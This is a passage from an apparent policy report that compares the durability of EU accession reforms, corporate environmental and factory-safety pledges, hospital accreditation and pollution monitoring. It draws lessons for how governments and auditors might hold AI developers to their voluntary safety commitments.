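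The studies also measured different things. A government can promptly adopt EU rules on food labels and working hours while it takes control of its courts, so a study that tracked only those rules would have missed the more important change. Much of what the EU demanded of candidates on courts and democracy was also not set out in detail in the law it could enforce against members. Four years of data were too few to rule out a decline that depended on an election.

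Poland's later history shows that backsliding can stop. Voters replaced the government in October 2023, and the Commission closed its procedure against Poland in May 2024, after the new government had presented plans to restore the courts' independence. The government was slower to carry out those plans, partly because the president could veto new laws. By then the EU had also been withholding large sums from both countries, a penalty it had barely used when they joined.

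### Bulgaria, Romania and the recovery fund

The EU had more doubts about Bulgaria and Romania, and it kept checking on them after they joined in January 2007. Under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, the Commission reported regularly on whether each country was meeting goals for its courts and its fight against corruption. Bulgaria also had a goal on organised crime. For the first three years the EU could respond to failure by refusing to recognise some court decisions from the two countries, but it never did.

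The reports therefore worked mainly by embarrassing the two countries, although other EU members gave the reports some weight. The Netherlands and others cited corruption and weak courts when they kept both countries out of the Schengen area, where people travel without border checks. Under separate rules, Bulgaria was also penalized in 2008, losing about €220 million in EU funds because of poor controls over how it spent them.

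While Romania was under this mechanism, its prosecutors won convictions against many senior politicians, and in January 2017 the Commission thought the monitoring could end fairly soon. A new government then tried to weaken the law on corruption and changed the laws governing judges. In November 2018 the Commission reported that Romania had moved backwards, and added eight recommendations. The monitoring did not prevent the reversal, but it detected it, which a single inspection in 2007 could not have done. The Commission formally closed the mechanism for both countries in September 2023, more than 16 years after it began.

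In 2021 the EU created a fund to help members recover from the pandemic. Each country agreed a list of reforms and investments with the EU, divided into milestones and targets, and the Commission pays when the country completes a group of them. Ordinary adjustment loans worked in much the same way, but the 2021 regulation also makes each new payment depend on the country not having reversed the milestones it completed earlier. In 2023 the Commission set out how it would calculate the amount a country could lose for a reversal.

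For example, a country might receive €200 million for a law that protects judges from political dismissal, then repeal it two years later. The Commission could withhold the same amount from the next payment, or reclaim it, unless the country restored the protection. In the example at the start of this section, dropping the reform would put the first $30 million at risk as well as the second.

The rule has two weaknesses. The Commission can easily see when a government repeals a law, but it has to look for reversals in practice when a government keeps the law and stops applying it. The fund's last payments are also due by the end of 2026. After that, the rule loses most of its force, because recovering money a government has already spent is much harder than withholding the next payment. The reforms will then depend on domestic support, the courts and the EU's other funds.

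### What carries over to AI developers

The timing problem is more severe for AI safety pledges than it was for loans. The World Bank held back a second tranche, while a company that signs a safety pledge gets most of its publicity on the day it signs. Paying in stages requires a payer, such as a government that buys AI services. The government could set one budget for several developers and divide it each year according to their testing records, much as Svensson suggested for aid. It would have to be willing to buy less from the company whose model it liked best if that company's testing record was poor.

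Dollar and Svensson's advice to look for reformers also applies reasonably well to AI companies. Among the companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, those whose business already fitted the commitments seem to have kept more of them. In a company, the equivalent of domestic politics is whether executives, staff and large customers want the practice for their own reasons. Kenyan businesses wanted price controls to end, and the reform lasted. AI companies' customers want reliable products, but few ask whether a developer has tested if its models could help someone make biological weapons, so such testing may have fewer defenders inside the company.

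Companies lack some of the protections that states have against reversing a reform. Polish voters could remove the government that had taken control of the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could fine Poland in the meantime. The public can't vote out a developer's management, and a court can do very little with an unenforceable pledge. A government usually needs a vote in parliament to repeal a reform, while a developer can publish a weaker safety framework at any time. However, a developer has far fewer people to organise than a state, so if its leaders want a practice, they are less likely to end up with a rule that isn't followed because nobody knows how to carry it out.

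The pressure on aid officials to lend has only a loose parallel in AI. AI summit organisers have no budget to spend by December, but they want many well-known companies to sign, and a company they criticise over its last promise may stay away from the next summit. This could help explain why governments did not publicly press the companies that missed the Seoul deadline, though a loss of interest would explain it equally well. Regulators who don't need companies to take part in a ceremony should find it easier to be strict.

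The recovery fund's rule on reversals would be the most useful one to copy, because developers have already weakened promises they had received credit for. The organisers of a voluntary pledge have no money to reclaim, but they could withdraw recognition. They could keep a dated list of what each signatory had completed, and remove a company's name if it later dropped one of those items without replacing it with something at least as strong.

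## Corporate pledges on emissions, chemicals and factory safety

Companies made voluntary promises about pollution and safety long before the first AI pledges. For some of these promises, researchers can compare companies that signed with companies that did not, because a regulator collected the same figures on both. Studies of AI developers have had almost no data of this kind.

### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

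More than a thousand companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a set amount by 2020. The targets were voluntary, but they should have been easy to check because each had a number and a deadline.

Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 of these companies in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*. Of these, 633 (61%) had met their targets and 88 (8%) had missed them. The researchers could find no information about the result for the other 320 (31%). When 2020 came, the Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its old target in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

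The success rate depends heavily on how many of the companies that reported no result met their targets. Among those that did report, 88% had met them. If all the others failed, the rate for the whole group was 61%. The true rate is probably closer to 61%, since a company that has met its target has good reason to report it.

Meeting a target is also weak evidence that the target changed anything. Each company chose its own target, and Richard Heede, who researches corporate emissions, told Columbia News Service that such commitments are often modest. The pandemic reduced travel and production in 2020, so some companies may have reached their targets without trying. A comparison with similar companies that had no target would help show what difference the targets made, but Lu and colleagues were instead studying whether anyone held the companies to account.

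Lu and colleagues found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their emissions targets. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged that they had fallen short, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missing". None issued a press release about it. The press covered just three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had admitted them, and none of the 320 cases in which a target disappeared. A company that kept quiet therefore ran almost no risk of bad publicity.

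Failure had no significant effect on share prices or trading volumes either, and neither media sentiment nor environmental ratings became significantly worse. With only 88 failures, a small penalty could have gone undetected. But companies benefited just from announcing new targets, because the announcements got wide press coverage and rating agencies treated them as good news.

Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce emissions results on fixed dates, as they do with profits, and that outside monitors pay particular attention to targets that disappear. The AI companies that signed in Seoul received closer scrutiny of this kind, partly because METR had only twenty companies to check. If an AI pledge had hundreds of signatories, they might not be checked as closely.

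### Members and non-members in the chemical industry

A trade association can press its members every year, which could make a pledge last longer than a target that a company sets for itself. The American chemical industry tried this after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade association codes, observes that associations have imposed them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

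In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes of practice, and made it a condition of membership. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, one code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

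Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

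King and Lenox could compare members with other companies because the US government makes chemical plants report their toxic releases whether or not they have signed a pledge. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

These data begin before the programme, so they allow a comparison of trends. In simplified notation, King and Lenox estimated

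$$I = \beta' x + \delta_1 M + \delta_2 P + \delta_3 MP + \varepsilon$$

Here $I$ is the proportion by which a company's weighted emissions fell in a year, and $x$ stands for characteristics such as its size and how dirty its plants were for their line of business. $M$ is 1 for members of the association, $P$ is 1 from 1990 onwards, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $I$ that the other terms don't explain. $\delta_2$ measures how much faster non-members improved from 1990 onwards than before, and $\delta_3$ measures how much the change for members differed from that.

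King and Lenox estimated $\delta_2$ at 0.108 and $\delta_3$ at −0.091, so after 1990 non-members' yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than two. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Without non-members for comparison, researchers could easily have credited Responsible Care with a fall that would have happened anyway.

One possible explanation is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. Membership may also have shielded companies from criticism. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because companies that follow the same code are harder to tell apart, and a member that has an accident can say it followed accepted practice.

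The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. In a second test, which covered only 1990 to 1996, members again improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this test had little relevant data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

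### Correcting for who joined

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked more closely at why companies join. In their raw figures, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% a year at other plants.

To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins, they used facts about a company's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical faces strong local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That gives Dow more reason to join Responsible Care, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to belong to the programme too. But pressure in New Jersey should not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. If plants like the one in Louisiana became cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, membership would be the likely cause.

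Using data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's final estimate is that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that plants don't copy cleaner technology from plants the same company owns in other states. That is doubtful for some companies, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on the assumption.

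Responsible Care's record on accidents looks much better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. For the larger estimate, they assumed that pressure from pollution regulators affects whether a company joins but not how often its plants have accidents. That estimate is too high if the pressure also makes managers more careful.

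Even the smaller estimate indicates that Responsible Care had some benefit. The two results can also be reconciled. Accidents damage a company's own equipment and injure its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Companies therefore already wanted fewer accidents, so a programme that only spreads advice might prevent accidents without reducing emissions.

### When outside certification became compulsory

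Critics had long complained that nobody checked members' reports. In October 2002 the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, reported the industry's response to his findings. According to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed certification by an outside body.

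The introduction of third-party certification was close to a natural experiment, since members suddenly faced a check that other chemical companies did not. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a moderate improvement, but plants report emissions every year, which makes the first result harder to explain away.

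The most likely reason is that the certifiers checked procedures rather than emissions. Responsible Care, like the international environmental standard ISO 14001, prescribed how a company should manage its pollution but let the company decide how much to emit. A plant with excellent procedures could therefore pass its audit while emitting as much as before. The auditors whom AI developers are hiring under the 2026 accord could have the same problem if they check whether a company has a monitoring team but not how often the monitoring catches a misbehaving model.

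King nevertheless thinks outside checks are useful. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance, but that effective ones also rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. His and Lenox's main example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to inspect its own reactors. It twice passed its private assessment of an operator to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute also oversaw fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so its success might be hard to repeat in a race between AI developers.

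### Early and late signatories

Companies that sign a pledge at the start may be more likely to act on it than those that sign once it is popular. The US Department of Energy and electricity industry representatives set up the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme for utilities to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions, which ran from 1995 to 2000. *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) found that early joiners were more likely than late joiners to cooperate in substance rather than only symbolically.

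They attribute this to the different pressures on the two groups. Late joiners can also see that a programme already has a good reputation, which they can share by signing. An earlier version of *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* warns that purely symbolic members may endanger the whole agreement.

The AI pledges show a similar pattern, though there is much less evidence. The first White House signatories scored higher than the later ones. Ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had published a framework by the end of March 2025, compared with two of the four late additions, but four companies are too few to support a conclusion. Still, organisers who boast of a growing list of signatories could ask each new one to show what it has already done before adding its name.

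The objection that good companies are more likely to join pledges also applies to comparisons of members with non-members. It is a serious problem for any study that finds members doing better, but much less so for one that finds them doing the same or worse, because the good companies should have raised the members' average.

Selection mostly ran the other way in Responsible Care, where King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong if their plants polluted more than plants of similar size in the same industry. Such companies had more to gain from the programme's reputation and from other members' advice. Selection can therefore make a pledge look either more or less effective than it is, and researchers need to find out who joined before deciding which way to correct for it.

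### The Accord and the Alliance in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western clothing brands responded with two five-year programmes for the factories that supplied them.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 brands, mostly European, and trade unions | Almost 30 brands, mostly North American |
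| Who could act against a brand that broke its promise | The unions, through binding arbitration | The member companies |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 600 to 700 |
| Share of repairs complete, by its own count | About 85% in May 2018, over 90% in June 2020 | 93% in December 2018 |

In both programmes, engineers inspected each factory for structural, electrical and fire hazards, published the results with a list of repairs, and returned to check whether the owner had made them. If an owner refused, every member of the programme had to stop buying from the factory. Each programme cut off more than a hundred factories in this way. An owner could therefore lose several large customers at once, and this threat remained for as long as the programme ran.

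The Accord also bound the brands to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration for failing to press their suppliers hard enough. Both settled, one for $2.3 million. No outsider had comparable power over the Alliance's members.

Given that difference, the similar repair rates are surprising. The programmes inspected different factories and each counted its own repairs, so the rates can't be used to judge which programme was better. But they suggest that the threat of lost orders, which both programmes used, contributed more to the repairs than the unions' right to sue. Progress was slow in both, and most factories missed their original deadlines.

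A third group of factories sold to neither set of brands, and the Bangladeshi government inspected them under a separate programme. By 2019 they had completed less than half their repairs. These factories were often smaller and poorer, so lack of money explains part of the gap. Self-selection is less of a concern here than in most voluntary schemes, because a factory came under the Accord or the Alliance when one of its customers signed, whatever the owner thought.

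The best evidence on cause and effect comes from an experiment that the economist Laura Boudreau ran with the Alliance in 84 factories. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many ignored the requirement. Boudreau randomly chose which factories the Alliance would press to comply first. Those factories complied more, and their measured safety improved slightly, with no sign of harm to wages or productivity. Factories with poor management gained little. The experiment tested only one part of the Alliance's work, so it does not show whether the Accord would have done better.

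### The handover to a local body

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. Many of its members moved to a successor called Nirapon, but a Bangladeshi court halted Nirapon's work in 2019. The Accord lasted longer, although factory owners and the courts pressed it to leave too. On 1 June 2020 it handed its inspections to the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body that factory owners, brands and unions govern together.

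The physical repairs probably survived, because an owner who has paid for a sprinkler system or a stronger column gains nothing by removing it. Daily practice is easier to reverse, since a manager can relock a fire exit in a minute to stop theft. The council kept inspecting factories and publishing their progress, but factory owners now help to run it even though it can cut them off, and campaigners feared that it would become more lenient.

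After the handover, a new agreement signed in September 2021, the International Accord, kept the brands' obligation to enforce the council's decisions and the unions' right to arbitration. The brands therefore remained under pressure from outside Bangladesh, even though the inspectors were now local. The Alliance's members had made no such contract with the unions, so when their programme ended, the workers it covered could not take anyone to arbitration.

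No disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza has since struck the export garment factories. That is encouraging, but such disasters were always rare, and safety still depends on what inspections cover. In 2017, a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory in the Accord, whose inspections did not include boilers at the time. In July 2021, a fire killed more than 50 people at a food factory outside all these programmes.

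To find out whether safety practices have lasted, an independent team would need to visit the same factories unannounced and compare its findings with the Accord's last inspections. Counts of completed repairs don't show this, because a repair that an inspector marked complete in 2018 normally stays on the list as complete even if conditions have since worsened.

### The banks that left together

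The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows what can happen when signing a pledge becomes a liability. Forty-three banks launched it with the United Nations in April 2021. Each promised to bring the emissions it financed to net zero by 2050, to set targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining, and to report every year. The alliance grew to more than 140 banks, helped by praise for its members from investors and governments before the Glasgow climate summit.

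In the United States, membership soon went from being a political advantage to a political risk. In October 2022, the attorneys general of 19 states, nearly all Republicans, began investigating the six largest American banks over their membership. The banks stayed for another two years, then began to leave a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 election.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs left |
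| 20 December 2024 to 7 January 2025 | Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan left |
| January 2025 | Canada's largest banks left |
| March 2025 | Several large Japanese banks left |
| April 2025 | The remaining members loosened the rules on limiting warming to 1.5°C |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS left |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance said it would close, after a vote of its members |

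All six American banks left within about a month, before Trump took office. Cutting financed emissions did not become harder that December, so the cost of compliance can't explain the timing. Each exit made the next one easier, because critics could no longer single out the banks that had left, and the banks that stayed stood out more.

Most of the American banks that left the alliance said they would keep working on their climate goals, though Wells Fargo dropped its main ones in February 2025. In a 2024 working paper, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net-zero commitments had not reduced their lending to the industries they had targeted, relative to banks without such commitments. If the commitments had little effect on lending, the alliance's collapse may not have changed it much either.

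AI developers went through the same change of government, but none appears to have publicly withdrawn from its White House commitments. They faced almost no pressure to withdraw, since no state was investigating companies for promising to test their models. Their silence in January 2025 is therefore little evidence of whether they would keep a pledge that became a political burden.

### Why some of the pledges held

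The factory repairs in Bangladesh are the clearest success among these pledges, although most of the pledges behind them came from the factories' customers, not the owners who made the repairs. An owner who ignored a bad inspection could lose orders within months, and inspectors checked the wiring itself rather than a policy about wiring. Responsible Care added outside inspectors in 2005 with neither feature, and this did not affect emissions. Companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets were not inspected and did not lose orders.

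Outside penalties are not always necessary. If Responsible Care did prevent accidents, it did so before outside checks began, probably because its members wanted fewer accidents anyway.

Large buyers of AI services could in principle copy the clothing brands and agree that they will all stop buying from a developer that fails an outside inspection. They would have less power than the brands did, because a brand could usually move an order to another of Bangladesh's thousands of factories. A company that has built its software around one of the few leading models would find it expensive to switch, and there might be no safer developer to switch to.

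## Certification and inspection cycles

Hospitals and factories often know when an inspector is coming. Researchers can look up the date afterwards and compare conduct before, during and after the visit, which is very hard to do for AI pledges. In the best of these studies, some improvements made for an inspection lasted for years, while others disappeared by the next day.

### Two hospitals in Abu Dhabi

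Joint Commission International, a non-profit that accredits hospitals outside the United States, sends a team to survey each hospital every three years. The team watches staff at work, interviews them and reads medical records. The hospital knows the survey date in advance.

Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, followed a private 150-bed hospital from January 2009 to December 2012, with its accreditation survey in December 2009. They sampled patient records at random every month, 12,000 in all, to track 27 measures, such as whether nurses assessed new patients within a day and whether patients had signed consent forms before surgery.

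The hospital's average compliance climbed steeply before the survey and lost a little of that gain immediately afterward. It then stayed at around 90% for three years, about 20 percentage points above its starting level.

The results for individual measures look worse. After the survey, the trend became significantly less favourable on 13 of the 27 measures and more favourable on only one. The level dropped significantly on seven and improved on two. Devkaran and O'Farrell think staff let some practices slip because the next survey was three years away and they had no incentive to keep them up.

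But these figures compare the hospital with its own trend before the survey, which could not have continued. One measure was whether surgical teams paused before operating to confirm the patient and the procedure. Its fitted line starts at 26% and rises by 7.5 points a month, so it passes 100% in the tenth month, before the survey took place. Part of the 15-point drop that the model estimates for this measure must therefore come from the line being too high. After the survey, the trend was almost flat, at about 0.15 points a month. The trend would also worsen sharply at a hospital that reached 100% and stayed there, so the three years at around 90% are better evidence about whether compliance lasted than the number of measures whose trend worsened.

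The improvement before the survey was also less widespread than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 74% of the measures had a significant upward trend, but in the results section 74% had any upward trend and 48% had a significant one.

Devkaran and O'Farrell acknowledge that they studied a single hospital. They did not compare it with a hospital that had no survey, and only seven of their measures concerned what happened to patients. The death rate did not change significantly. Many of the other measures depended on whether staff had completed a form, and a nurse can record that a patient's pain has been reassessed without asking the patient.

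*Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability* (Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues) studied a 650-bed public hospital over eight years and three surveys.

| Period at the larger hospital | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Year before the first survey | 89.2% |
| After the first survey, 2008 | 95.2% |
| After the second survey, 2011 | 96.3% |
| After the third survey, 2014 | 97.4% |

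Devkaran and colleagues did not find compliance rising before the second and third surveys and falling after them, as would be expected if staff had relaxed between visits. Compliance drifted down after the first survey, but the declines after the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that a hospital that has reached a high level will probably stay there, especially if it builds the standards into its daily routine.

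The conclusion is plausible, but a hospital at 95% has little room to improve before a survey, so a rise before each survey and a fall after it would have been hard to see. Devkaran and colleagues also note that they can't know what would have happened without the later surveys. Staff may have kept up their work because they knew the inspectors were coming back. One of the researchers worked in the hospital's quality department, which may have affected the choice of measures, although the researchers rechecked samples of the data.

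### How far the hospital results generalise

The evidence for this pattern comes from very few places. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* (Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies and found only four that tracked hospitals with an interrupted time series. Devkaran's group wrote three of them. The fourth covered a Saudi hospital where nine of 12 measures improved, but staff warned that some figures could be biased because they relied on people observing their colleagues.

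Compliance decayed more in American hospitals when surveys were still announced in advance. The Joint Commission, the parent of Joint Commission International, summarises research on data from 1995 to 1997 which found that hospitals complied more as a survey approached and that this benefit began to shrink once the survey was over.

In Mexico, accreditation may never have improved care. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* compared accredited hospitals with others over time and found no clear benefit. Deaths among diabetes patients rose in the accredited hospitals relative to all other public hospitals, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when the comparison included only hospitals run by the health ministry.

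*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a wider review, is more positive. Of its 24 studies of patient outcomes, 15 reported a benefit and five reported none. But better hospitals may be more likely to seek accreditation, just as better companies may be more likely to sign pledges. The only randomised trial in the review found little or no association between accreditation and performance. The Abu Dhabi studies are therefore good evidence that a hospital can keep up its paperwork and procedures for years after a survey, but much weaker evidence that its patients are better off.

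### Surprise visits to American hospitals

The Joint Commission now visits American hospitals without warning. AcademyHealth, an American organisation for health researchers, says the visits come every 18 to 36 months and last a week. A hospital that loses its accreditation can suffer serious damage to its reputation and may have to close.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, compared patients admitted during a survey week with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. They used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Since hospitals didn't choose the week, and the two groups of patients had similar characteristics and illnesses, any difference in mortality probably came from the survey.

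In survey weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjusting for small differences between the two groups of patients, Barnett and colleagues found a reduction of 0.12 percentage points, or about one death for every 830 admissions. When they assigned survey dates at random 1,000 times, the real reduction was larger than 99.5% of the changes the random dates produced. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted reduction was 0.38 percentage points.

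Mortality rose again after the inspectors left. It isn't clear what staff did differently during the inspections, because the number of admissions, the length of stay and the rates of several complications did not change significantly. The margin of error on the main result runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be tiny.

Surprise inspections may still have a lasting effect. Hospitals now train their staff to be ready for a survey at any time, so care in ordinary weeks may be better than it would be with announced dates. Barnett and colleagues compared survey weeks only with the weeks around them, so they could not have detected a year-round benefit.

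The result exposes a practical problem with random audits. In the models of inspection described earlier, an inspector finds out what a firm was doing before the inspection, but a hospital inspector who stays for a week mostly sees how staff behave once they know they are being inspected. This may help explain why, according to Devkaran and colleagues, the only two published comparisons of announced and unannounced surveys, from Australia and Denmark, found no more breaches in the unannounced ones. An unannounced auditor of an AI developer should probably start with the previous months' test records and monitoring logs, which staff can't improve in a week without falsifying them.

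### Air pollution every sixth day

The United States limits fine particles in the air, and every county has to meet the standard. If a county fails, new factories there must use the cleanest available technology whatever it costs, and the state can lose federal money for roads. Yet many monitoring stations take a reading only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead.

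Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to study particle pollution at 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. The readings showed 1.6% less pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, roughly the average difference between weekends and weekdays. Pollution did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days.

Little in nature or business runs on a six-day cycle, so the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule. Zou found no gap around stations that took readings every day or stations that measured pollutants without a legal limit, where nobody had a reason to time their pollution. When 490 of the stations on the six-day schedule closed, the gap around them disappeared.

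The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was much larger when a county was in danger of failing. It was more than 7% if particle levels in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap if they had been far below it.

Polluters don't seem to have produced this pattern by moving dirty work from monitored days to unmonitored ones, which would have left total pollution unchanged. After a station closed, pollution rose on the days it would have taken readings and barely changed on the others. So the air was a little cleaner on one day in six, and the improvement did not last into the next day.

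Zou can't tell which factories cut their emissions, but local governments seem to have helped. When they expect bad air, many issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, a difference of roughly 100 warnings out of 6,232. Counties with many makers of wood products also tended to have large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days. These plants usually run well below capacity, so they can shift production more easily than a coal power station that runs around the clock.

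Zou doubts that picking the days at random would work well here. Crews have to visit the stations and send filters to a laboratory, so somebody local needs to know the dates, and local governments are among those with a reason to pass them on. More frequent readings look more promising. At stations that took one every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and indistinguishable from zero, though Zou still found a response at some of these stations that were far from a daily monitor. The cost is also modest. In a 1993 estimate, a station cost about $21,000 a year with readings every sixth day and $41,000 with daily ones.

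Constant monitoring can also fail if people with something to hide control the equipment. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American air monitors for signs that someone had strategically switched them off, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. AI developers monitor their own training and internal use, so an auditor should check for hours when the monitoring was off as well as read the alerts.

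### What stayed and what did not

| Setting | Did people know the date? | Improvement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Abu Dhabi hospital | Yes | Steep rise in compliance before the survey | Small drop, then about 20 points above the starting level for three years |
| Larger Abu Dhabi hospital | Yes | From 89.2% to 95.2% compliance | Stayed above 95% through two more surveys |
| American hospitals | Not until the inspectors arrived | 0.12 points fewer deaths | Returned to the old level |
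| American air monitoring | Yes, a year ahead | 1.6% less pollution | Returned to the old level the next day |

The type of improvement explains how long it lasted better than knowing the date in advance does, since people knew the date in the cases with the most and the least lasting improvement. The Abu Dhabi hospitals introduced forms, checks and routines that took little effort to continue once staff had learned them. Extra vigilance during a survey week is tiring, and a factory that cuts production loses sales every day, so people had a reason to go back to normal as soon as nobody was watching.

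The studies also differ in what they measured, which may matter. Devkaran and colleagues measured what staff wrote down, Barnett and colleagues measured deaths, and Zou measured pollution. If the Abu Dhabi hospitals had kept filling in the forms but taken less care, their compliance figures would look the same.

An AI developer's written release procedure, in which named people must sign each step, resembles the hospital routines and could well stay in use between audits. Holding back a finished model while a team repeats its tests is more like cutting a factory's production, so developers are more likely to drop that part of the procedure.

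### What an ISO 14001 certificate covers

Most industrial certificates cover a *management system*, the procedures an organisation uses to set goals, assign responsibility and check its own work. ISO 14001, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the best-known standard of this kind for the environment. To earn the certificate, a plant must identify how it affects the environment, set targets, train its staff, measure its progress, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also commit to obeying the law and improving over time.

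The standard sets no limit on emissions. Suppose one paint factory emits 10 tonnes of solvent a year and aims for 9, while another emits 100 tonnes and aims for 95. Both can hold the certificate if they follow their procedures, so a customer cannot tell from the certificates that one emits ten times as much as the other.

Good procedures might still reduce pollution, because managers who measure their waste often find cheap ways to cut it. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American plants that were major sources of air pollution, and reported in 2005 that certified plants had reduced their emissions more than the others. The difference remained after they allowed for each plant's earlier emissions and legal record and tried to correct for differences between plants that seek certification and those that don't.

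The management researchers Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann reported in 2011 that certified plants differed in how thoroughly they followed the standard in daily work. Plants that followed it closely had better environmental results than those that held the certificate but neglected the procedures. This second group is a clear case of decoupling, though all its members had passed an outside audit.

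The two findings are compatible. If six of ten certified plants follow their procedures and cut emissions by 10%, while the other four ignore them and cut nothing, the average reduction is 6%. Certification then looks worthwhile on average, but a buyer who picks a certified supplier at random has a 40% chance of picking one that certification didn't change.

Potoski and Prakash studied the standard's early years, and early joiners of voluntary programmes tend to be more serious than late ones. That may be one reason they found a benefit when later research found none from compulsory certification in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They examined whether certified plants improved, so their result also does not show whether a plant works less carefully in the year after an audit than in the month before it.

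### When the plant pays its auditor

A company that wants an ISO 14001 certificate chooses and pays the certifying body, so a strict auditor risks losing the client to a more lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

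From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the regulator, which could fine or close a plant that broke the limits. The rules for auditors looked strict. An auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, needed a new licence every two years, and could lose the licence for filing a false report.

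Plants could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably hadn't taken them. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

Duflo and colleagues randomly put half of 473 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
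- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also visited some of the plants under the old rules and found that auditors there had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit in 29% of cases. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

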